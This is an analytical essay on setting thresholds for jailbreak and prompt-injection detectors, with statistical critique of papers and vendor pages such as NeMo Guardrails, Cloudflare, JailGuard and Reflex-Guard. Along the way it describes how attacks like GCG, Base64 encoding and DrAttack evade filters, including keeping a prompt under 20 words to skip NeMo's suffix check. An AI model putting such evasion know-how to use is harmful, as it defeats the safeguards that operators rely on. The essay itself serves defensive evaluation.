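| Classifier | Rule | Threshold | TPR | FPR |
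|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden | 0.48 | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | Zero-miss | 0.13 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | Youden | 0.37 | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | Zero-miss | 0.15 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.80 | 100% | 3% |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful texts means flagging another 53 benign ones. For Llama, the two rules agree because the classifier separates harmful and benign texts almost perfectly.

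A zero-miss threshold depends on a single text, the lowest-scoring attack in the sample, so one wrong label can ruin it. It also doesn't guarantee zero misses on new data. With 100 attacks in the sample, a new attack from the same source has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all of them, and by the 3/n rule the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Kezins and colleagues found such misses among the 10,000 harmful texts they used elsewhere in the study, some of which scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold in the table. Catching those texts would require a threshold near zero.

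The study mainly aimed to obtain mathematical guarantees, which also depend on the threshold. Kezins and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to the internal representations of harmful texts and calculated the share of each distribution that scores above the threshold. For BERT, this share was 55% at the Youden threshold and 100% at the zero-miss threshold. They describe the increase as a dramatic improvement in coverage, but the FPR also rises from 6% to 59%. The 55% is also well below the 86% that the classifier caught in the test at the same threshold, so either the 100 test texts were unusually easy or the Gaussian fits poorly.

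### Minimum expected cost

The cost rule makes the trade-off explicit. Let π be the base rate, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. The expected cost per request is

(1 − π) × FPR × C_FP + π × (1 − TPR) × C_FN

and the rule picks the threshold with the lowest value. The table applies it to the invented detector, with 100 attacks in 100,000 requests and a cost of 1 for each false alarm. The last three columns give the total cost for three possible costs of a missed attack.

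| Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 65 | 850 | 6,700 | 65,200 |
| 0.7 | 999 | 35 | 1,349 | 4,499 | 35,999 |
| 0.5 | 2,997 | 15 | 3,147 | 4,497 | 17,997 |
| 0.3 | 7,992 | 5 | 8,042 | 8,492 | 12,992 |
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If each miss counts as a loss of 10, a threshold of 0.9 gives the lowest total loss, and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are all worse than having no filter. At 100 per miss, 0.5 and 0.7 tie for the lowest total, at about 4,500. At 1,000 per miss, 0.3 gives the lowest total.

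Nobody knows exactly how much worse a missed prompt injection is than a false alarm, but an operator can apply the rule with a rough estimate. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 1,998 false alarms and catches 20 more attacks, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The same calculation for the other steps shows that 0.9 is the best of the four thresholds when a miss is between 6 and 27 times as bad, 0.7 between 27 and 100, 0.5 between 100 and 500, and 0.3 above 500.

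The base rate affects the choice of threshold as much as the costs do. If attacks were ten times rarer, a miss would have to cost about ten times as much to justify the same threshold. The rule treats the base rate and the TPR as fixed, but an attacker who finds a prompt that gets through can send it again. If they do, the cost of the first miss should include the cost of the later misses.

When a detector's scores are calibrated probabilities, the operator can skip the sweep and use Elkan's rule:

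block when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With costs of 1 and 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01. That seems to contradict the table, where the best thresholds for these costs are 0.5 and 0.7. The difference comes from the base rate. Suppose the example's scores are calibrated on the validation set, where one prompt in six is an attack. In traffic where one request in a thousand is an attack, the same score corresponds to a much lower probability. If π₀ is the share of attacks in the validation set, the score s at which to block satisfies

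s/(1 − s) = (C_FP/C_FN) × ((1 − π)/π) × (π₀/(1 − π₀))

For a miss that costs 100, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 999 × 0.2, or about 2. That makes s about 0.67, which falls between the two tied thresholds. For a cost of 10, s is 0.95, and for a cost of 1,000, it is 0.17. An operator who applied 0.01 directly to these scores would block far too much.

### Maximum TPR within an FPR budget

With an FPR budget, the operator fixes a limit α in advance and picks the lowest threshold at which the FPR is no higher than α. Lowering a threshold never reduces the TPR, so this gives the highest TPR within the budget. The operator doesn't need to know the base rate or how harmful each type of error is, and can set the threshold using only legitimate prompts, which are much easier to collect than realistic attacks.

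The budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Choosing 0.7 in the example, to keep the FPR at 1%, makes sense only if a miss is between 27 and 100 times as bad. The budget also doesn't guarantee how many attacks the detector catches. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes anomaly detectors that learn only from a model's activations on safe text. Two of the detectors for the model Qwen3 8B had almost the same AUC, 0.915 and 0.917, but at an FPR of 5% they caught 42.9% and 58.1% of unsafe examples.

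Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, used a budget of 3%. Their system, Guarded-V2X, screens text that reaches language models from vehicles, roadside equipment and human operators. One of its layers is a classifier with a threshold of 0.42, for which they report an FPR of 2.7% and a miss rate of 2.0%.

They give figures for two other thresholds, which is more than many papers do, but the figures can't all be right:

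| Threshold | FPR | Miss rate | Reported accuracy | Accuracy implied on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| 0.42 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.55 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 97.2% | 96.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.42 can't reduce the miss rate of one classifier on one data set, since every attack that scores above 0.42 also scores above 0.30. Every split of the data has equal numbers of benign and adversarial examples, so accuracy should equal one minus the average of the two error rates, but the accuracies at 0.30 and 0.55 don't match that either. The paper describes calibrating the threshold on the training set in one place and on the development set in another.

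Dewangan and Msahli also write that a threshold of 0.42 minimises cost, but they don't state the costs of a miss and a false alarm alongside that claim. Their formula multiplies each error rate by its cost and adds the results, leaving out the base rate. With their reported error rates, this formula gives 0.42 a lower cost than 0.55 if a miss costs more than about a third as much as a false alarm. If the formula included a base rate of one in a thousand, a miss would have to cost about 300 times as much as a false alarm for 0.42 to be the better choice.

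The paper's security results don't show what effect the threshold had. In a configuration with the default threshold of 0.5, 57.2% of attacks got through, while none did in one with a threshold of 0.42. But the second configuration also had additional layers of defence and was tested against a different type of attack.

### What a finite sample guarantees

An operator who sets a threshold so that 1% of sampled legitimate prompts exceed it hasn't shown that the FPR on future prompts will be 1%. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the difference, though they didn't set any thresholds this way in their own experiments. Take m legitimate prompts that played no part in building the detector, and set the threshold so that at most a share q of them score above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is then no higher than

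q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

The second term is the margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds how far a sample's distribution is likely to be from the distribution it came from. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.689/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. If the measured FPR is 1%, the true FPR is at most 5.3%, with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 18,400 prompts.

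The DKW margin is wide because it covers every threshold at once, including those near the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest. An operator with a 1% budget only needs a bound for the upper tail, and an exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter one there.

Suppose the operator decides in advance to allow k false positives among m legitimate prompts, and sets the threshold just above the (k+1)th-highest score. If scores don't tie, the true FPR exceeds a value r only if k or fewer of the m prompts fall in the top share r of the distribution. This has the binomial probability of k or fewer successes in m trials with success rate r. The r at which that probability equals 5% is a 95% upper bound on the true FPR.

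| Legitimate prompts | False positives at a measured 1% | DKW bound on the FPR | Exact bound on the FPR | Most false positives that still guarantee 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 14.6% | 4.7% | None possible |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.3% | 1.7% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 83 |

To be 95% sure that a threshold keeps the false positive rate (FPR) within 1%, an operator who sets it using 1,000 legitimate prompts can allow at most four false positives, a measured FPR of 0.4%. With fewer than 299 prompts, even a threshold that produces no false positives doesn't give that assurance.

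If Guarded-V2X's FPR of 2.7% comes from 27 false positives among the development set's 1,000 benign examples, the same calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.7%, above the 3% budget.

Neither bound covers missed attacks, and both assume that the sampled prompts are independent and come from the same source as future traffic. If either assumption fails, a larger sample doesn't help. Chen and colleagues report FPRs between 12% and 92% on two kinds of harmless text that were absent from their training data, before they adjusted the scores with a few labelled examples.

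### What a stable range adds

Some papers report a range of thresholds over which results barely change. *Jailguard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a detector of the same name, tested on GPT-3.5 and on MiniGPT-4, which accepts images. The detector makes altered copies of an input, eight by default, and runs the protected model on each. Attacks tend to fail when their wording changes, so the responses to an attack differ more from one another than the responses to an ordinary question do. The score is the largest divergence between any two responses.

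Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.001 to 1 on a development set containing 70% of their data. For text, accuracy was usually highest between 0.01 and 0.05, and most ways of altering the input kept it at around 80% from 0.01 to 0.1. They chose 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. The result therefore doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.02, and a moderate change in the scores wouldn't ruin the detector's accuracy. When they instead measured the differences between responses by mean squared error, the scores for attacks and benign inputs were closer together, and accuracy became sensitive to the threshold.

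However, accuracy can stay stable across a range of thresholds while the error rates change substantially. In the invented example, accuracy on the validation set stays between 92.5% and 95% as the threshold goes from 0.7 to 0.3, while the FPR rises from 1% to 8%. Zhang and colleagues also plot precision and recall, which move in opposite directions throughout JailGuard's stable range. At the chosen threshold for text, JailGuard caught 86.1% of attacks and flagged about 14% of benign inputs, far more than any of the budgets above allow. If one input in a thousand were an attack, its precision would be about 0.6%.

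The range also applies to only one configuration. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of altered copies from 2 to 32, recall on text rose from 66% to 100%, but accuracy for most methods peaked at 6 to 14 copies and then fell. More copies mean more chances for two harmless responses to differ, so a threshold of 0.02 gives a higher FPR with 32 copies than with 8.

### Leaving the choice to the customer

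A vendor can leave the choice of threshold to its customers. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, a documentation page for a security service that filters traffic to web applications, describes a score from 1 to 99 on which lower numbers are more suspicious. Customers write their own rules based on the score. The page suggests blocking scores below 50 as a strict setting, below 30 as moderate and below 20 as conservative, and calls the moderate setting a good balance for most applications. It gives no error rates, so a customer can't tell how many attacks or legitimate requests each setting would block.

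Cloudflare's page describes a procedure for choosing the threshold. The customer first logs requests that score below a value such as 40, without blocking them, and reviews the prompts. If many are legitimate, the customer lowers the threshold to around 25. If attacks are getting through, the customer raises it to around 50. The customer starts blocking only once confident in the setting. For less certain cases, Cloudflare suggests a challenge, which adds friction without refusing the request.

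This procedure has an advantage over a benchmark because it uses the customer's own traffic and needs no labelled data at the start. It also gives a good estimate of the FPR. Nearly all traffic is legitimate, so the FPR is close to the number of legitimate prompts in the log divided by the total number of requests.

The log is much less useful for finding missed attacks, because it contains only prompts below the logging threshold. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining traffic would hardly help. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented detector lets through 15 attacks among 96,918 requests, so a sample of 1,000 would contain 0.15 attacks on average. To estimate the miss rate, customers would have to send their own test attacks.

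### The case for a fixed default

A fixed default such as 0.5 is simple and works on the first day, before an operator has any labelled data. A tester who keeps the developer's default also avoids tuning the threshold on the test data, a problem described in the previous section, so the results fairly measure the product as most customers will run it.

A common default threshold makes detectors easier to compare in a limited sense, but it doesn't show how well each one separates attacks from legitimate prompts. Kezins and colleagues trained their three classifiers on the same data with the same loss function, yet the Youden thresholds were 0.37, 0.48 and 0.80. Comparing them at 0.5 would put each classifier at a different point in its trade-off between catching attacks and flagging legitimate prompts. Comparing TPR at a fixed FPR avoids this, and a benchmark can report it alongside the results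 at the default.

A lack of labelled data justifies using a default threshold only at the start. Setting a threshold from an FPR budget requires only legitimate prompts, which most operators soon collect. With 299 of them, an operator can set the threshold just above the highest score and be 95% confident that the FPR on similar traffic is at most 1%. A detector called SHIELD uses a similar zero-false-positive rule. A threshold set this way may miss many attacks, but so may a default of 0.5, where the operator would know neither the FPR nor the share of attacks missed.

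## Perplexity thresholds in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for placing checks around a language model, includes two filters that use perplexity, with default thresholds of 89.79 and 1845.65. *Jailbreak Protection*, the reference page for the filters, explains where both numbers come from and gives enough data to reconstruct part of a threshold sweep.

### Why some attacks have high perplexity

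For a text of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is a token's probability given the tokens before it. NeMo Guardrails computes perplexity with gpt2-large, a small model by current standards.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated jailbreak, adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the target model more likely to comply. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the suffix becomes a jumble of word fragments and punctuation with very low probabilities. Handwritten jailbreaks use ordinary sentences, for example in a role-play or a story. Their perplexity looks normal because it measures how predictable the wording is, not what the text asks for.

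Because perplexity is averaged over tokens, a long prompt can mask an unusual suffix, while a single odd token can dominate a very short text. For example, if a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 and follows 20 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 447. If it follows 180 such tokens, the figure is only 37. For short text, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good" and 1044.97 for the same sentence with "goodd".

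### The first filters and later tests

Perplexity filters for jailbreaks date from 2023. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and the threshold with the best F2 score, which weights recall more than precision, was 997. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

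To reduce these false positives, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. Its F2 on the test set was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without adversarial suffixes. This stopped nearly every GCG attack on five models, but it also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, with rates from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model used to compute perplexity. A second version checked the text in windows of ten tokens, so that fluent text elsewhere in the prompt could not mask a high-perplexity suffix, and flagged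 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered false positive rates on this scale untenable for a filter that drops the prompts it flags.

They also changed the attack so that it searched for low perplexity as well as compliance. With a modest weight on perplexity, the attack nearly always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% of attempts passed the windowed filter. The attack also lost most of its effectiveness. With the suffix shortened to ten tokens, 32% of attempts passed the windowed filter.

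The filters did much worse in later tests on broader collections of attacks. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran Jain and colleagues' filter with GPT-2 on 1,844 attacks and 9,543 benign prompts, and it caught 9.1% of the attacks. The reported accuracy implies an FPR of about 9.8%, so the filter flagged benign prompts slightly more often than attacks. On a second collection, with role-play jailbreaks but no GCG prompts, it caught about one attack in 376 and flagged roughly 15% of benign prompts. Flagging *low* perplexity instead would have worked better on that collection.

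Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity detector on fluent jailbreaks at five thresholds and got no detections in 3,000 records. These records are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests because they come from only 100 prompts, and any prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four. By the 3/n rule, with n = 100, the detector could still detect as many as 3% of such prompts.

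In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that the automated attack BEAST raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples.

### The length-per-perplexity threshold

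The first filter in NeMo Guardrails divides the length of an input by its perplexity and flags the input if the result is above 89.79. Long, fluent text therefore scores high, while a GCG prompt with a length of 200 and a perplexity of 1,000 scores only 0.2. At a perplexity of 20, an input is flagged only if its length exceeds about 1,800, or around 300 English words if length is measured in characters (NVIDIA doesn't give the unit). The filter suits the long role-play jailbreaks that people share online, but it could also flag an article that a user pastes in for a summary.

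The threshold is the mean score of a sample of jailbreaks from AdvBench and two other public collections, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat. The non-jailbreaks come from the same sources, plus 1,000 ordinary instructions from a data set called Dolly. NVIDIA publishes these statistics for the score:

| | Jailbreaks | Non-jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| First quartile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
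| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Third quartile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |

At the default threshold, the filter catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of the non-jailbreaks. If one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, those rates would give a precision of 0.4%, or nearly 240 false alarms for every jailbreak caught.

The mean is an arbitrary threshold for a distribution this skewed. Half the jailbreaks score below 47.32, but a few very high scores pull the mean up to almost twice that. If NVIDIA added ten jailbreaks with scores of 1,380 to a sample of 1,000, the mean would rise from about 90 to 103, while the median would barely move. The ten new jailbreaks would be very easy to catch, but the higher threshold would make the filter miss more of the original ones. The mean is also calculated without the scores of legitimate prompts,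 so the 7.44% FPR is a result of the rule rather than a limit that anyone chose.

NVIDIA measured both rates on the same data it used to calculate the mean. Choosing a threshold on test data usually makes a detector look more accurate than it is, but the effect should be small here because taking a mean doesn't involve searching for a threshold with good error rates.

### A coarse sweep from the quartiles

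The quartiles provide several more operating points. Three-quarters of jailbreaks score above their first quartile of 12.90, so a threshold there has a TPR of 75%. A quarter of non-jailbreaks score above their third quartile of 18.78, so a threshold there has an FPR of 25%. Neither rate can rise as the threshold rises, which bounds the missing values.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 75% to 100% | 50% |
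| 12.90 | 75% | 25% to 50% |
| 18.78 | 50% to 75% | 25% |
| 47.32 | 50% | 7.44% to 25% |
| 89.79 (default) | 31.19% | 7.44% |
| 116.94 | 25% | Up to 7.44% |

Lowering the threshold to the median would catch half the jailbreaks, but the resulting FPR is unclear. Given the extra detections, it would be a minor drawback at 8% but a very large one at 25%. The Youden index is 23.75 percentage points at the default threshold and at least 25 at every lower threshold in the table, even if the unknown rates take their worst possible values. The default is therefore not optimal by this index, though the index is a poor guide when attacks are rare.

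The quartiles are least informative at low FPRs, which matter most in deployment. An operator who can accept an FPR of at most 1% can tell only that the threshold must be higher than 89.79 and that the TPR will be no more than 31.19%. The 99th percentile of the non-jailbreak scores would give the threshold directly, but NVIDIA doesn't publish it. No threshold can catch a jailbreak with an FPR of zero, because the highest score in the data belongs to a non-jailbreak.

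Connecting the table's points with straight lines would be guesswork, because a quarter of the non-jailbreaks lie somewhere between 18.78 and 3,418.62. The points are compatible with an AUC from about 0.56 to 0.90, which ranges from a nearly useless detector to a fairly good one. NVIDIA also doesn't give the number of prompts in each class, so readers can't calculate sampling intervals for the two published rates.

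### The prefix and suffix threshold

The second filter computes the perplexity of an input's beginning and end separately and flags the input if either is above 1845.65. Checking the ends separately keeps a long, fluent request from masking the high perplexity of a GCG suffix. The filter checks only inputs of more than 20 space-separated words, which excludes the short messages that produced many of the high scores Alon and Kamfonas found.

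NVIDIA generated 50 prompts with GCG and set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among them. It reports that the filter detects 49 of the 50, which follows from the choice of threshold, since only one prompt scores below it. If NVIDIA had used the fifth-lowest perplexity, the filter would have detected 46.

If the 50 prompts are independent, the exact binomial calculation used above for FPR budgets gives 95% confidence that the threshold catches at least 90.9% of new GCG prompts from the same source. The expected TPR is 49/51, or 96.1%. The binomial calculation allows for a threshold chosen from the sample, whereas the Wilson interval for 49 of 50 (89.5% to 99.6%) assumes that the threshold was fixed before anyone saw the scores.

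A test on new attacks would replace this inference with a measurement. If the filter caught 294 of 300 new GCG prompts, for example, the interval would be 95.7% to 99.1%. The test would be more useful if it included attacks from a different source, such as longer searches, other target models or Jain and colleagues' low-perplexity version of GCG. The 50 original prompts can't show how well the filter would detect any of these. NVIDIA also doesn't report this filter's TPR on its sample of jailbreaks. Results from Zizzo and colleagues suggest it would be low.

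A simpler option for attackers is to keep the whole prompt within 20 words. One successful GCG attack that Alon and Kamfonas quote is 20 words long when split at spaces.

The filter has an impressive FPR, flagging only 0.04% of the non-jailbreak data. That could be one prompt in about 2,500 or two in about 5,000. Even with the smaller sample, the upper bound of the Wilson interval is only 0.23%. With an FPR of 0.04% and a TPR of 98%, precision would be 71% if one request in 1,000 were a GCG attack, but 2.4% if only one in 100,000 were.

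One setting switches on both filters. Together they flag between 7.44% and 7.48% of the non-jailbreaks, and nearly all the false alarms come from the length-per-perplexity filter. An operator worried only about GCG could raise that filter's threshold far above 89.79 and lose very little detection.

### Warnings and disclosure

NVIDIA states that both filters are for English only and will flag significantly more legitimate prompts in other languages or in code. This fits what Alon and Kamfonas found, so the published FPRs don't apply to a coding assistant or a multilingual service. It is less obvious why the length-per-perplexity filter would flag more of these prompts, because it gives unfamiliar, high-perplexity text a lower score. The warning would make sense for long, repetitive code, whose tokens are easy to predict, but NVIDIA gives no figures for code or for other languages.

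NVIDIA's staff reviewed the length-per-perplexity filter's false positives and found mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts. If some of these false positives were actually jailbreaks, the true FPR is below 7.44%. But reviewing only flagged prompts can't reveal jailbreaks that were labelled benign and that the filter missed. Benign prompts can also be mislabelled as jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, reviewed ToxicChat for NVIDIA and counted slightly fewer jailbreaks than the 226 that its labels indicate.

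The system-like prompts, by contrast, are legitimate text that the filter handles badly. NVIDIA considers the filter generally safe for simple question answering and for applications that retrieve documents to answer questions. Developers whose users write long instructions can expect more false alarms.

The setup guide doesn't help operators find such problems. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* has them copy both defaults into a configuration file and try one GCG-style prompt and one harmless question, "What can you help me with?" The question can't trigger either filter at these thresholds. Its six words are too few for the prefix and suffix check. The other filter divides length by perplexity, which is never below 1, so a 26-character text can't score above 26. An earlier edition, NVIDIA's *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, has the same two defaults.

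NVIDIA deserves credit for disclosing the model that computes the scores, the data, the rule for each threshold and the resulting error rates, because readers need these details to see how weak the two rules are.

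## Similarity and embedding thresholds

An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a vector of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors u and v agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching components, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Many systems scale every vector to length 1, so the cosine is u · v. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so requiring a similarity of at least 0.8 is the same as requiring a distance of at most 0.63.

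### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Encoders tend to crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a positive similarity, and how high it is depends on the encoder. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8. Suppose a detector has to find those pairs using a cosine threshold of 0.8. Tacheny's figures for the share of pairs accepted and for precision imply these operating points:

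| Encoder | Pairs accepted | Precision | Implied TPR | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 52% | 6% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 72% | 11% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 70% | 13% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 89% | 26% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 100% | 77% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 100% | 79% |

The encoders rank the pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings are between 0.81 and 0.86. Most of the difference therefore comes from where each encoder's scores fall on the scale. Replacing all-mpnet with gte-base without changing the threshold would raise the FPR from 6% to 79%.

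Tacheny's remedy fits an increasing curve for each encoder that converts cosine similarities to a scale of human similarity ratings. At a threshold of 0.8 on that scale, precision was between 79% and 86% for every encoder. The curve makes a threshold easier to reuse across encoders, but it doesn't make any encoder better at separating similar pairs from dissimilar ones, because it preserves the ranking of the pairs. Its output estimates how similar people would find two texts, not the probability that one of them is an attack.

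The Hugging Face model card for *bge-small-en-v1.5*, the encoder in Reflex-Guard, warns that similarity scores from BGE models lie roughly between 0.6 and 1, although this is less of a problem in version 1.5. The card recommends choosing a threshold based on the similarities in one's own data.

Similarity scores also vary by language. *LionGuard 2* (2025) compared English sentences with their translations, which should mean the same thing. With the encoder bge-m3, the average similarity was 0.797 for Malay, 0.692 for Chinese and 0.641 for Tamil. If attacks score similarly, a library of English attacks with a threshold of 0.7 would miss a typical Tamil translation of its own entries. *SEA-BED* (2025) reports similarities of 0.75 to 0.81 between unrelated sentences for one multilingual E5 encoder. A multilingual MiniLM encoder gave related pairs involving Burmese only about 0.12 to 0.59.

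The evidence on text length is more mixed. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With a BGE encoder, a homogeneity score closely related to the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that such effects may come from shifts in meaning within a text and from pooling, the step that combines token vectors into one, rather than from length itself. An operator would still have to allow for these effects, since long prompts often change subject.

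*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no component of its embeddings that correlated strongly enough with relative length to change cosine similarity much. This is only weak evidence that length has little effect on cosine similarity, because many weak correlations can together change it, and the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, compared with the roughly 0.015 expected by chance for 4,410 independent examples.

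### Nearest neighbours and trained classifiers

A nearest-neighbour detector gives a prompt x the similarity of the closest attack in its library:

s(x) = max over stored attacks a of cos(x, a)

Adding an attack to the library can raise a prompt's score but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the TPR and FPR can only rise or stay the same as the library grows. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* recommends adding new attacks continually. This is sensible, but operators who do this have to keep checking the FPR.

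A classifier trained on embeddings of both legitimate prompts and attacks can give more weight to the dimensions that separate them and less to those that reflect topic or language. In *LionGuard 2*, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large matched English with Malay and Tamil less closely than two other encoders but gave the best results on the moderation task.

*Reflex-Guard* includes a k-nearest-neighbours classifier in its comparison. The classifier's threshold applies to the share of harmful examples among the five closest training prompts, not to cosine similarity. If the five count equally, a threshold of 0.25 requires at least two of them to be harmful, as does any other threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.4. A cosine threshold of 0.25 would flag almost everything with a BGE encoder.

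### Reflex-Guard's two thresholds

Reflex-Guard uses a default threshold of 0.25, chosen on validation data. Its best classifier was then tested on three types of attack absent from its training data: GCG; Base64 attacks, which encode the harmful request as a string of letters and digits; and DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and hides it in a harmless-looking template, such as a research or teaching scenario.

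| Attack | Prompts | Mean score | Standard deviation | Recall at 0.25 | Recall at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 60 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack | 60 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0% | 100% |

The GCG and Base64 results hardly help in choosing a threshold, because their average scores are more than seven standard deviations above 0.25. Reflex-Guard decodes Base64 text before computing the embedding. Without that step, Base64 recall at 0.25 was only 7%.

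DrAttack is the only one of the three for which the threshold matters. The developers swept it. The table converts their recall on DrAttack into the number of prompts caught, and also gives their recall on harmful prompts in general:

| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught (of 60) | General recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 99.2% |
| 0.02 | 60 | 98.9% |
| 0.03 | 60 | 98.7% |
| 0.04 | 45 | 98.1% |
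| 0.05 | 35 | 97.6% |
| 0.06 | 20 | 97.0% |
| 0.07 | None | 96.5% |
| 0.25 (default) | None | 95.9% |

Recall on DrAttack falls from 100% to zero as the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.07. The drop looks sudden partly because the sigmoid squeezes low scores together. In logits, the distance from 0.03 to 0.07 is about 0.9, the same as from 0.29 to 0.50.

The paper also reports that most DrAttack scores are between 0.019 and 0.023, which is probably a mistake. With those scores, the classifier would miss most of the attacks at a threshold of 0.03, but in the sweep it caught all of them. The sweep implies that all 60 scores are at least 0.03 and below 0.07: 15 are below 0.04, 10 are between 0.04 and 0.05, 15 are between 0.05 and 0.06, and 20 are higher. Their mean must then be between 0.047 and 0.057, which fits the reported mean of 0.05, and a standard deviation of 0.008 is just possible.

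If the range were correct, DrAttack's scores would overlap with those of legitimate prompts. Among 2,000 benign prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, the median score was 0.0003, the 99th percentile was 0.0087, and the maximum was 0.027. The claim that lowering the threshold to 0.03 causes no false positives is based on these figures.

But these results conflict with those at the default threshold of 0.25, where the same classifier had a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 95.9%. On roughly balanced data, that implies an FPR of about 5%, but the FPR at 0.25 has to be zero if no benign prompt scores above 0.027. An FPR of 5% at 0.25 would also mean an FPR of at least 5% at 0.03. The paper takes all its benign prompts from AlpacaEval, so a difference in source doesn't explain the conflict.

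General recall at the default threshold is also uncertain. It is 95.9% in the sweep, 99.1% in the accompanying text and 98.7% in a table of recommendations. The text describes a loss of 0.4 percentage points when the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.03, but lowering a threshold can't reduce recall.

### Would a threshold of 0.03 survive?

Reflex-Guard chose its threshold of 0.03 with DrAttack in mind. It is the highest threshold in the sweep that catches all 60 DrAttack prompts, and it lies just above the highest benign score. The 100% recall was therefore measured on the same prompts used to choose the threshold. By the 3/n rule, the miss rate on new prompts from the same source could still be 5%, and a reworded template might evade detection more often. A fair test would keep the threshold at 0.03 and use new DrAttack prompts as well as an attack that played no part in the choice.

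The benign prompts are a bigger problem because the classifier learned what legitimate text looks like from 13,000 other AlpacaEval prompts, so it may partly recognise that collection's style. Legitimate prompts from elsewhere could score much higher, especially hard-benign ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes substantial false-positive rates when classifiers screen legitimate questions about attacks. The lower threshold is only 0.03, so even a small upward shift in benign scores could cause many false alarms.

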